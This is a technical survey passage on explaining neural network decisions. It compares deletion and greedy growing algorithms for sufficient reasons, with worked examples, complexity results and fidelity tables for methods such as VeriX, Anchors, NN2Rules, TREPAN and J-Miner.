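For inputs of 0 and 1, this network computes x₁₀ OR (x₁ AND … AND x₉). When every feature is 1, the output for class 1 is 1.4. Changing x₁₀ to 0 lowers it by 0.9, while changing any other feature to 0 lowers it by 1. VeriX would rank x₁₀ as the least important feature, free it first, and return the other nine. If the features can range from 0 to 1, the bounds in VeriX+ and the lead used by De Palma and colleagues give the same bad order. LIME would usually rank x₁₀ highest, because it alters many features at once and the other nine matter only when all of them are 1.

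### Fewer and cheaper queries

Plain deletion needs one query per feature, and the queries tend to get harder as more features become free. Several methods speed it up. If the verifier settles every query, all of these methods except QuickXplain return the same set as plain deletion when they test features in the same order.

Binary search tests features in batches, starting by trying to free the first half of the order in one query. If the verifier proves this safe, plain deletion would also have freed every feature in the batch, because of monotonicity. If the query fails, the method splits the batch and tests the parts in the same order, down to single features where necessary. On the convolutional GTSRB network, with the VeriX order, Wu and colleagues first cut the average time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds by checking the most likely rival classes first, since a query can stop as soon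 as one rival outscores the original prediction. Binary search then cut the average time to 394 seconds, and the average size stayed at 569.0 pixels.

Batches waste time when most of the remaining features have to stay, because nearly every batch fails and needs splitting. De Palma and colleagues therefore use binary search only until a query about a single feature fails, then continue one feature at a time. They also reuse work between queries, starting the verifier from the ReLU splits it made for the previous query and the counterexample search from the input that came closest to changing the class. They report speed-ups of up to 13 times on networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times on networks with 100.

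Bassan and Katz skip queries whose answers they can infer. In a parallel search, they look for single features that can change the class when altered alone. Every sufficient reason must contain these features, so the deletion algorithm can keep them without a query. They also look for pairs of features that can change the class together. Once the algorithm has freed one member of such a pair, it must keep the other. On MNIST, with a limit of one hour per image, they combined these shortcuts with binary search and a faster search for counterexamples. The combination settled 40.4% more features on average than their reimplementation of the method of Ignatiev and colleagues, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller when time ran out.

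QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for problems with too many constraints, also splits the features into halves. But when it cannot free the first half, it tries to free the second half before returning to the first. It therefore frees features in a different order from plain deletion, so the final set can differ.

Take the function x₁₀ OR (x₁ AND … AND x₉) again, with x₁₀ first in the order and the others after it in numerical order. Plain deletion and binary search both return nine features. QuickXplain proceeds as follows:

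1. It tries to free x₁₀ and x₁ to x₄ together, which fails.
2. It tries to free x₅ to x₉, which succeeds because x₁₀ is still fixed.
3. It splits the first group. It cannot free x₁₀ and x₁ together, but it can free x₂, x₃ and x₄.
4. It cannot free x₁₀ alone, but it can free x₁.
5. It tries x₁₀ once more, now with all the other features free, and has to keep it.

After seven queries, QuickXplain returns only x₁₀. It can also return a larger explanation than plain deletion does. Take the function (x₃ AND x₆) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃), with six features in numerical order and an input of all ones. Plain deletion keeps x₃ and x₆, while QuickXplain frees x₄, x₅ and x₆ together and then has to keep x₁, x₂ and x₃. Both results are subset-minimal.

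In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, QuickXplain helped most when the order was poor. For the fully connected GTSRB network with the older VeriX order, replacing binary search with QuickXplain reduced the average explanation from 529.4 to 485.0 pixels but raised the time from 234 to 287 seconds. Switching to the better VeriX+ order saved far more pixels, reducing the average to 333.6 with binary search. Using QuickXplain with that order reduced the average only to 333.4 and raised the time from 150 to 196 seconds.

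Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, instead reduce the computation each query takes. They merge neurons that behave alike to get a smaller network whose outputs are intervals. These intervals always contain the original network's outputs, so any rule the verifier proves for the smaller network also holds for the original.

If the proof fails, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay. If it doesn't, the merging caused the failure, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries the proof again.

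Their simplified example has three input features and three hidden neurons. For the input (0,1,1), the network outputs 15 for the first class and 46 for the second, so it predicts the second. The table shows what happens when the algorithm frees feature 1 and then feature 2.

| Features still fixed | Hidden neurons merged | First output | Second output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | All three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Proof |
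| 3 | All three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Undecided |
| 3 | Two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Proof |

Bassan and colleagues prove that their method returns the same set as plain deletion. It took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. An explanation on GTSRB still took 10,235 seconds on average, or almost three hours, compared with six and a half hours for plain deletion.

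### When queries time out

Plain deletion keeps every feature that the verifier cannot decide whether to remove, so the explanation can contain superfluous features. Wu and colleagues replaced the complete verifier in VeriX with DeepPoly, which propagates bounds but never splits the problem. The average MNIST explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the average GTSRB explanation grew only from 357.0 to 385.2. They let the MNIST pixels change by 5% but the GTSRB pixels by only 0.5%, and bounds alone were often enough to decide queries over such a small range.

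A faster method can therefore give shorter explanations than plain deletion within a time limit, even if both would return the same set when run to the end. With 100 seconds per MNIST image, Bassan and colleagues' explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for plain deletion. With 10,000 seconds per GTSRB image, the averages were 231 and 502.

After a timeout, De Palma and colleagues' variant lists the undecided feature as part of the explanation but leaves it free in later queries, so the verifier has a larger region in which to find counterexamples. On the MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, where plain deletion had found no counterexamples in four hours per image, the variant found them for an average of 207 pixels in 74 minutes. Another 249 pixels remained undecided, and the whole explanation was about 1% larger than before.

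These counterexamples don't prove that the 207 pixels are necessary, because they may depend on changes to undecided pixels that the explanation later fixes. De Palma and colleagues show this in a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features. Plain deletion frees the eighth feature, but their variant keeps it because it finds a counterexample when the undecided seventh feature is also free.

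## Building a rule condition by condition when exceptions are allowed

Exact rules about image classifiers often run to hundreds of pixels, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) describes exact sufficient reasons in general as usually too big in practice. One cause is that a single exception, however rare, disqualifies a shorter rule. Suppose a network outputs class 1 whenever at least ten of its 100 binary features are 1. At the input of all ones, an exact rule needs ten conditions. But if every input is equally likely, fewer than one in 10¹⁷ has fewer than ten ones, so a rule with no conditions, which always predicts class 1, is almost always right.

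Many methods therefore accept a δ-sufficient reason. Fix the features in S at their values in x and draw the others at random. S is a δ-sufficient reason if the class stays the same with probability at least δ:

v(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ] ≥ δ

Here z is a random input, and v(S), the value of S, is the fidelity of the matching rule. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) uses binary features and makes every input equally likely, so v(S) is the share of ways to fill in the free features that keep the class. Other researchers draw z from a dataset or from altered copies of x, which can give the same rule a very different value.

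### How Anchors grows a rule

Anchors is a well-known method of this kind. Its forerunner, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest rule with high fidelity by adding the best condition at each step. Anchors keeps several candidate rules at once:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that x satisfies.
3. Estimate the fidelity of these candidates on random inputs that meet their conditions, and keep the B best.
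4. If a kept candidate might reach the threshold δ, draw more samples until its confidence interval lies entirely above or below δ.
5. Repeat from step 2. Among the rules that pass, return the one with the widest coverage.

This is a beam search of width B. With B = 1, it is an ordinary greedy method. Alibi, an open-source library that includes Anchors, uses B = 1 by default, according to the documentation of Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*.

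Anchors needs fewer samples because it draws them mainly for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Each round draws one sample for the candidate with the highest estimated fidelity and one for the candidate among the others with the highest upper confidence bound. Sampling stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by at most a tolerance ε. With high probability, the chosen candidate's fidelity is then within ε of the best candidate's. This guarantee covers only one step of the search and does not imply that choosing the best candidate at each step leads to the shortest rule.

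The search also does not guarantee the widest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues define the ideal rule as the one with the largest coverage among all those that reach the threshold, but they call finding it intractable because the number of possible rules is exponential. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method by reusing earlier rules, keeps the same objective.

A candidate can also be scored without sampling. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, argue that sampling could be infeasible for large images unless the method first groups the pixels into patches. At each step, their greedy algorithm fixes the feature that most increases the smallest change to the remaining free features that would alter the class. They estimate this change with an attack, which may miss a smaller one, so a high score does not prove that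 no smaller change would alter the class.

### Checking the fidelity that Anchors reports

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues compared the fidelity that Anchors reports with a near-exact count. They trained small networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because a program can translate such a network into a logical formula. A second program then estimated how many inputs meet a rule's conditions and how many of those the network assigns to the rule's class. The second program's guaranteed error margin was wide, but earlier tests had found typical errors of about 4%.

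The researchers computed rules for 300 test inputs from each of three datasets, with a threshold of 0.95. Anchors reported an average fidelity of about 0.99. The table shows how far this was from the fidelity found by counting, first over all inputs that meet the rule's conditions, then over only those that also differ from the original input in at most half of the remaining features.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
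|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On Adult, a reported 0.99 therefore corresponds to a counted fidelity of roughly 0.65. The count gives every combination of features the same weight, including combinations that no real person has, while Anchors, for tabular data, fixes the rule's conditions and takes the rest of each sample from a real row. A rule can be right for 99% of realistic people and 65% of all possible combinations of features, so the gap does not show that Anchors estimated its own quantity badly.

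*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) reports a similar gap for images of the digits 3 and 5. With a threshold of 0.95 and a beam of width 5, the rules from Anchors kept the class far less often than intended, about 66% of the time in one comparison. The paper measured this on samples from a model of what such digits look like, whereas Anchors fills the free parts of an image from another picture.

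### A short rule that growing misses

Even with perfect estimates of fidelity, growing can miss the shortest rule. Take five binary features, all inputs equally likely, and the function

f = [x₁ = x₂] OR (x₃ AND x₄ AND x₅)

At the input of all ones, fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees class 1. With δ = 0.95, this is the only valid rule with two conditions, and no single condition is enough. The table shows the value each possible addition would give.

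| Features already fixed | Value now | After adding x₁ or x₂ | After adding one of x₃, x₄, x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| x₃ | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The growing method adds conditions on x₃, x₄ and x₅ because each one helps a little immediately. Fixing x₁ alone doesn't help, since x₂ still matches it half the time. The method therefore returns three conditions instead of two. If we replace x₃, x₄ and x₅ with m such features, it returns m conditions, while the shortest rule still has two.

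A beam of width 3 fills up with x₃, x₄ and x₅ in the first step. A beam of width 4 also keeps x₁ or x₂, so the search finds the two-condition rule in the next step. With m features like x₃, x₄ and x₅, the beam needs width m + 1. Imprecise sampling can also help by accident. The best first step here gains only 0.0625, which is less than Alibi's default tolerance of 0.1, so the search may pick x₁ and then find x₂.

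Growing can also return a superfluous condition. When it explains [x₁ = x₂] OR (x₃ AND [x₄ = x₅]) at the input where every feature is 1, it adds x₃ first, which raises the value from 0.625 to 0.75. After that, no single feature raises the value further. If the method breaks ties in numerical order, it adds x₁ and then x₂, and returns all three features even though x₃ is no longer needed.

### A short rule that deleting misses

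When exceptions are allowed, deletion no longer has the guarantee it had for exact rules. Suppose two features can each be 0, 1 or 2, and all nine inputs are equally likely. The network outputs class A when both features are 1 or neither is, and class B when exactly one is.

| Conditions | Inputs covered | Of these, class A | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First feature is 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
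| Second feature is 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| None | 9 | 5 | 5/9 |

With δ = 0.5, deletion starts from two conditions and cannot remove either, because a single condition has a value of only 1/3. The empty rule is valid, so the two-condition result is not even subset-minimal. Growing would have returned the empty rule immediately.

Arenas and colleagues give an example with three binary features and δ = 5/8, in which a decision tree outputs class 1 unless exactly two of the features are 1. At (1,1,1), the only valid rules have all three conditions or none, so a method that starts with all three and removes one at a time never reaches the empty rule.

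### Why decision trees become hard

A decision tree asks about one feature after another until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. Checking an exact rule on a tree takes linear time, so deletion quickly finds a subset-minimal exact explanation. But Arenas and colleagues prove that when exceptions are allowed, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every tree, input and δ, unless P = NP. Finding a minimum one is also hard for every fixed δ with 0 < δ ≤ 1.

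The proof about subset-minimal reasons starts from a logical formula made of short clauses, in which some variables have assigned values and the rest are random. The problem is to decide whether one can withdraw some of the assigned values without lowering the average number of satisfied clauses. Arenas and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, then build a tree in which v(S) equals the average share of satisfied clauses, so a fast method for finding subset-minimal reasons would also solve the formula problem. In this proof δ is part of the input and can vary with the tree. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for any fixed δ below 1.

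They also identify two cases that remain easy. In the first, every part of the tree shares only a few features with the rest. An algorithm can then work up from the leaves, storing the best achievable probability for each combination of subtree, permitted number of conditions and choice among the shared features. This finds even a minimum δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time, as long as the number of shared features stays below a fixed limit.

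The second case is a monotone model, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. If a program can quickly count the inputs with class 1, repeated deletion finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason. For a class 1 decision, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the share of matching inputs with class 1, and fixing one at 0 never raises it, so deletion can always remove the features fixed at 0.

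Deleting conditions one at a time may take more than one pass. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with the function x₁ OR x₂ at the input (0,1). The value is 3/4 with no conditions, 1/2 with x₁ = 0 alone, and 1 for any rule that includes x₂ = 1. Let the threshold δ be 0.6. If deletion tries x₂ first, it cannot remove it, because x₁ = 0 alone gives only 1/2. It then removes x₁. On a second pass it can also remove x₂, because the empty rule has a value of 3/4.

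### Properties that greedy methods rely on

The two failures come from different properties of v. The first property, monotonicity, here concerns the value of a feature set rather than the model. A value function is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it:

v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S)

The others concern the gain from adding a feature i, which is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). A value function is submodular if this gain never grows as S gets larger, and supermodular if it never shrinks. For example, the number of different topics that a set of books covers is submodular, because a new book never adds more new topics after the set has grown. If v is 1 when a set of keys opens a lock that needs two keys, and 0 otherwise, then v is supermodular, because either key adds value only when the set already contains the other.

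Deletion requires monotonicity, as it does with exact rules. The nine-input example is not monotonic, because adding a condition to the empty rule lowers the rule's value from 5/9 to 1/3.

Growing a rule needs submodularity, which ensures that a feature with no gain now will have none later. The function in the five-feature example is not submodular, because x₂ has no gain at the start but a gain of 0.4375 once x₁ is fixed. It is not supermodular either, because the gain from x₃ falls from 0.0625 to zero once x₁ and x₂ are fixed, although it rises to 0.125 when only x₄ is fixed. The function is monotone, so deletion with δ = 0.95 returns a subset-minimal set, which is {3,4,5} or {1,2} depending on the order of deletion.

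Explanations of single decisions have none of these properties in general. Bassan and colleagues note that greedy methods inspired by submodular functions can still explain such decisions well in practice, but without a guarantee.

### Averaging over all inputs

The situation improves if we ask which features determine the network's decisions on average. Bassan and colleagues define a global value as the mean of v(S) over random inputs x. This is the probability that a random input x has the same class as a second input z, drawn at random from those that agree with x on S. S is a global δ-sufficient reason if this probability is at least δ. Such a reason lists features without fixing their values, so a loan applicant cannot learn from it which of their own details led to the refusal.

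The global value is monotone for every distribution of inputs. To see why, take two classes and group the inputs by their values on S. If a share p of a group has class 1, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another binary feature splits the group into two parts with weights P₁ and P₀, in which the shares of class 1 are g₁ and g₀. The probability of agreement then rises by

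2 · P₁ · P₀ · (g₁ − g₀)²

which is never negative. In the nine-input example, the global value is 0.506 with no features, 0.556 with one and 1 with both. With δ = 0.5, deletion now removes both features.

If the features are also independent of each other, the global value is supermodular, because fixing another feature in the formula replaces the square of an average difference with the average of the squared differences, which is at least as large. In the nine-input example, the second feature adds 0.049 on its own but 0.444 after the first.

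Independence matters here because a feature's gain can shrink once a related feature is known. Suppose the class equals x₁, and x₂ tends to agree with x₁. Then x₂ is informative on its own but adds nothing once we know x₁. In Bassan and colleagues' example of this kind, the gain from x₂ falls from 0.08 to zero. Features in real data are often related in this way.

For contrastive sets, the global value is the probability that the class changes when we redraw the features in S and keep the others. This equals one minus the global sufficient value of the features outside S, so the contrastive value is submodular whenever the sufficient value is supermodular. The table summarizes the results.

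| Value function | Monotone | Submodular | Supermodular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision, sufficient or contrastive | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| Global, sufficient | Always | Not in general | If features are independent |
| Global, contrastive | Always | If features are independent | Not in general |

### What deletion guarantees for global explanations

The deletion algorithm starts with all features. As long as it can remove some feature and keep the global value at δ or more, it removes the one whose loss leaves the highest value. Because the function is monotone, the result is subset-minimal. (The printed pseudocode stops as soon as one feature has become impossible to remove, even if others could still go.)

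This takes polynomial time whenever a program can compute the global value quickly. For decision trees with independent features, the program goes through pairs of leaves. For a neural network, it can use a dataset as the distribution, run the network on every row, and compare the classes of all pairs of rows that agree on S. The features need not be independent for this method. With 20 features, deletion computes the global value at most 210 times.

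The guarantee holds only for the dataset, and it can be trivial. If no two rows have the same income, each row matches only itself on income, so the single feature "income" has a value of 1 whatever the network does. The method is more informative when features have few values and the dataset has many rows for each combination of values.

Bassan and colleagues contrast this with single decisions, for which they prove that finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason of a network is NP-hard even when the dataset has one row. But in the hardness proof, the free features take values from that row, which creates new inputs, while the fast global method compares only rows already in the dataset.

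For δ = 1 on a domain that allows every combination of values, there is exactly one subset-minimal global reason. It contains every feature that can change the class of some input while the other features stay fixed. Deletion therefore finds the smallest reason regardless of the order in which it tries the features, although each step needs a proof over the whole domain. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that there can be more than one subset-minimal reason when some combinations cannot occur. For example, if only (0,0) and (1,1) can occur and they have different classes, either feature is enough by itself.

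Simas also examined a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks determined the tree's answer on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to determine it for all 4¹⁶ possible combinations of values.

Below δ = 1, there can be many subset-minimal global reasons instead of just one. For example, if a function outputs the majority value of 21 binary features, then for some values of δ all 352,716 sets of 11 features are subset-minimal global reasons.

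### What growing guarantees for global explanations

The growing algorithm starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest global value, until that value reaches δ. The printed pseudocode stops one feature too early, while the value is still below δ. For contrastive sets and independent features, this value function is monotone and submodular, which limits how much larger the resulting set can be than the smallest one.

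Suppose the smallest valid set has k features and the current set falls short of δ by some gap. Adding all k features would close the gap. By submodularity, their separate gains at this point add up to at least the gap, so the best one closes at least 1/k of it. Every step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the previous gap. If r is the gap just before the last addition, the final set has at most

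1 + k · ln(δ/r)

features. For example, if three features are enough for δ = 0.4 and the gap before the last addition was 0.01, growing returns at most 12. For single decisions, Bassan and colleagues prove that no bounded approximation factor is possible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Bassan and colleagues use a 1982 theorem by Laurence Wolsey to derive an approximation factor of order ln|D| for a dataset with |D| rows. They call this factor constant because they hold the dataset fixed. However, the proof also assumes that the features are independent within that dataset. Every combination of feature values must then occur in it, so n features require at least 2ⁿ rows, and ln|D| is at least 0.69n. An explanation containing all n features is already at most n times the minimum size, so the ln|D| bound adds little.

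Sufficient reasons are harder to find by growing because the gain from adding a feature increases as other features are chosen. Bassan and colleagues add a term to the factor to account for how much a feature's gain depends on the features already chosen. Their proof first removes every feature with no initial gain, on the ground that such a feature must be redundant. The five-feature function [x₁ = x₂] OR (x₃ AND x₄ AND x₅) is a counterexample. The table gives its global values for growing and deletion with δ = 0.85.

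| Step | Growing: features chosen | Value | Deletion: features left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.508 | All five | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.516 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 0.531 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.563 | 1, 2 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.563 | Stops | |
| 5 | All five | 1 | | |

Features x₁ and x₂ have no gain at the start, but without them the value never exceeds 0.563. Growing therefore adds them last and returns all five features, while deletion finds the minimum of two. With m features in place of x₃, x₄ and x₅, growing returns m + 2 features where two are enough, so it has no constant approximation factor. Deletion does better here because removing x₁ while x₂ is still fixed immediately shows how much the pair matters, but in general it guarantees only a subset-minimal set.

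## How many rules a whole network needs

Global reasons include features but no classes, so describing a whole network still takes a set of rules, which can contain thousands of rules. Some of this size is unavoidable because no smaller set describes the function the network computes. The rest comes from the algorithm that produced the rules, and a better algorithm could remove it.

### Length forced by the function

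The parity function assigns an input of n binary features to class 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and to class 0 otherwise. A rule that fixes fewer than n features leaves at least one free, and flipping that feature changes the number of ones by one, which changes the class. The rule therefore covers inputs of both classes and cannot be exact. Every exact rule must fix all n features, so it covers a single input. Half of the 2ⁿ inputs have class 1, so an exact description of class 1 takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules with n conditions each.

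For n = 10, that makes 512 rules and 5,120 conditions, even if class 0 is the default and needs no rules. No method, greedy or exhaustive, can find a smaller rule set.

Allowing exceptions does little to reduce the number of rules needed. A rule with fewer than ten conditions is right on exactly half of the inputs it covers. Using k of the 512 exact rules, with class 0 as the default, gives a fidelity of 1/2 + k/1024, so 90% fidelity still takes 410 rules.

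A network that computes parity can nevertheless be tiny. If s is the number of ones among the ten features, the sum

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 9)

equals 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. Ten ReLUs are enough, so a small network does not guarantee a small rule set.

The bound applies to rules in which each condition fixes one feature. Wurm's more expressive rules can also test whether exactly r of t conditions hold. Five such rules describe class 1, one each for inputs with exactly 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 ones.

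### Converting a network exactly

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes an algorithm that turns a ReLU network into a list of rules with the same output on every input. It works only with categorical features, so the user must first divide numeric features such as age into ranges.

Their example network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each possible value has its own input, which is 1 if the tomato has that value and 0 if not. Because every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, the formulas for the two hidden neurons simplify to

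a = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)

b = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

The network outputs "ripe" if a + b − 1 is at least 0.

| Tomato | a | b | a + b − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ripe |
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |

The resulting list has two rules for ripe tomatoes, "red and medium" and "red and big", and every other tomato is unripe. For larger networks, NN2Rules works through the layers in order:

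1. For each neuron in the first layer, it finds combinations of feature values that guarantee that the ReLU is on, and others that guarantee that it is off. It stores each combination as a rule, together with the neuron's output under that rule. This output is a weighted sum of the features if the ReLU is on and zero if it is off.
2. For a neuron in the next layer, it takes one rule from each incoming neuron, joins them with "and", and discards contradictory combinations. Under a joined rule, every incoming output is a known weighted sum, so the neuron's own input is one too.
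3. It splits each joined rule into cases in which this sum turns the neuron on or off, as in step 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to the output neuron and keeps the rules that lead to the positive class.

In the tomato network, both hidden neurons output medium + big when the tomato is red, so the output neuron receives 2·(medium + big) − 1, which is positive for medium and big tomatoes. Every step divides inputs into cases without approximating anything, so the final list of rules has 100% fidelity.

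Lal and Mithal applied the algorithm to networks with two hidden layers of six and three neurons. They also tested a shorter list containing only the rules that apply to at least one training example. The table shows the number of rules for the positive class.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, exact list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity of short list where the network is wrong |
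|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery (admissions) | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On the Adult dataset, about 96% of the rules apply to nobody in the training data, and dropping them lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point. The exact list is seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 distinct positive examples in the training data, because it has to match the network on all 108,864 combinations of values, whether or not anyone has them.

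On Nursery, dropping 38 of the 280 rules leaves 98.5% fidelity overall, but only 53.1% on the test examples that the network misclassifies. These examples barely affect the average because the network is right 98.8% of the time, but they are the ones that matter to somebody who wants to find out why the network makes mistakes.

### Length added by the algorithm

These lists are long partly because of a shortcut in NN2Rules. Its rules always fix the first feature before the second, the second before the third, and so on. Two rules are then compatible only if one begins with the whole of the other, which makes them quick to join. Joining two lists of n rules leaves at most 2n rules, out of n² possible pairs. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order also breaks broad rules into many narrow ones.

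Suppose the class of an input is the value of the last of ten binary features. One rule with one condition describes class 1, but NN2Rules has to fix the other nine features first, so it returns 512 rules with ten conditions each. It returns a list of the same size for parity, where no shorter list exists. We therefore can't tell from the length of an exact list how much of it is unavoidable. Lal and Mithal did not compute the smallest exact lists for their four datasets, so we don't know how many of the 12,802 Adult rules are necessary.

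Evolutionary search can add length too. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with a population of rule sets, combines and alters them at random, and favours those that best match a network's outputs. In one experiment on diabetes data, the rule sets averaged 103 conditions. When the search also favoured rule sets with fewer conditions, the average fell to 5.8, and the share of patients classified correctly went from 72.0% to 72.4%. Nearly all the conditions were therefore unnecessary, at least for classifying patients.

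### Growing a small tree

A method can also fix the size in advance and accept whatever fidelity results. An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, use to approximate a network with a decision tree. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule, so a tree with 15 splits contains 16 rules. TREPAN grows the tree as follows:

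1. Label the training examples with the network's classes, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a split could raise fidelity most. Its score is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Generate random inputs that reach this leaf and run the network on them, until at least 1,000 examples are available.
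4. Find the single-feature test that best separates the classes. Then try to improve it by adding conditions, which gives tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
5. Split the leaf and return to step 2. Stop at 15 splits, or earlier if every leaf almost certainly contains only one class.

TREPAN is a greedy method. Craven and Shavlik include the size limit because, in some domains, a tree might have to be very large to describe a network with high fidelity. The table compares their results with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the training data.

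| Dataset | Splits, TREPAN | Fidelity, TREPAN | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, TREPAN | Accuracy, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 9.2 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 10.0 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 11.2 | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

On the protein data, C4.5 needed 155 splits and was still less accurate than TREPAN with ten. TREPAN's splits are more complicated, but its tree still has only 36 conditions in total. One reason for the difference is that an ordinary algorithm has fewer examples left as it moves down the tree, while TREPAN can always generate more and have the network label them.

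Like methods that grow a single rule, greedy trees can miss features that matter only in combination. If all inputs are equally likely and the network's class depends only on whether x₁ = x₂, a tree with three splits can match the network exactly. An ordinary greedy tree could use all 15 splits on irrelevant features and agree with the network only half the time.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree agrees with the correct labels more often than with the network it is meant to describe. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, explains why this can happen. When a network misclassifies an input, a rule set can match the network's answer or the correct one, but not both. Raising fidelity on such inputs lowers accuracy, and rules with 100% fidelity repeat every mistake the network makes.

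Zhou argues that researchers had confused two goals. Those who want an accurate classifier that people can read, and use the network only to get one, should judge the rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Those who want to understand the network itself should do the opposite. For them, rules more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because such rules cannot show how the network works.

In the NeuroRule experiments, Kodavanti and colleagues chose rule sets by how well they matched the network, but reported how accurately the final rules classified patients. In one comparison on heart-disease patients with unusual measurements, the rules were right 85.7% of the time and the network 71.9%. The rules must therefore have disagreed with the network on at least 13.8% of these patients, so their fidelity was at most 86.2%. Shortening the diabetes rules barely changed their accuracy, but it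 may have changed their fidelity.

### Fidelity against size for language models

Running a method at several sizes shows how much fidelity each increase adds. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for small language models fine-tuned to classify text. The method translates the model's internal activations into words from its vocabulary. Each variable records whether a certain word is among the strongest translations at any position in the text, whether or not the text itself contains that word. J-Miner ranks the variables by how differently they behave in the two classes, keeps the best K, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output.

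| Task | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Formal or informal style | 83.3% | 92.3% | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| Toxic comments | 77.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 81.7% | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment of short posts | 69.8% | 79.5% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 58.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
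| Average | 76.7% | 85.0% | 88.8% | 91.3% |

Each fourfold increase in the number of variables adds less than the one before, about 8, 4 and then 2.5 percentage points on average. But the tasks differ so widely that one variable describes the spam classifier better than 64 describe the sarcasm classifier.

Gao and colleagues also checked how much of the shortfall comes from the ranking, which scores each variable separately. An exhaustive search for the best pair of variables reached 82.1% fidelity on new texts, compared with 81.1% for the two top-ranked variables, so a better search would gain little with two variables. For three tasks, they could determine the smallest number of variables that gives 90% fidelity on the data used to build the rules: one for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. These minimums apply to weighted sums of J-Miner's variables, and other kinds of condition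 could need more or fewer.

K counts variables, and a weighted sum of few variables can correspond to thousands of ordinary rules. If a sum gives 15 variables equal weight and outputs class 1 when at least eight are active, describing class 1 takes 6,435 rules, one for each choice of eight. Gao and colleagues also fitted formulas of at most five conditions joined by "and" and "or", which are closer to the rules discussed so far. These formulas averaged 86.0% fidelity.

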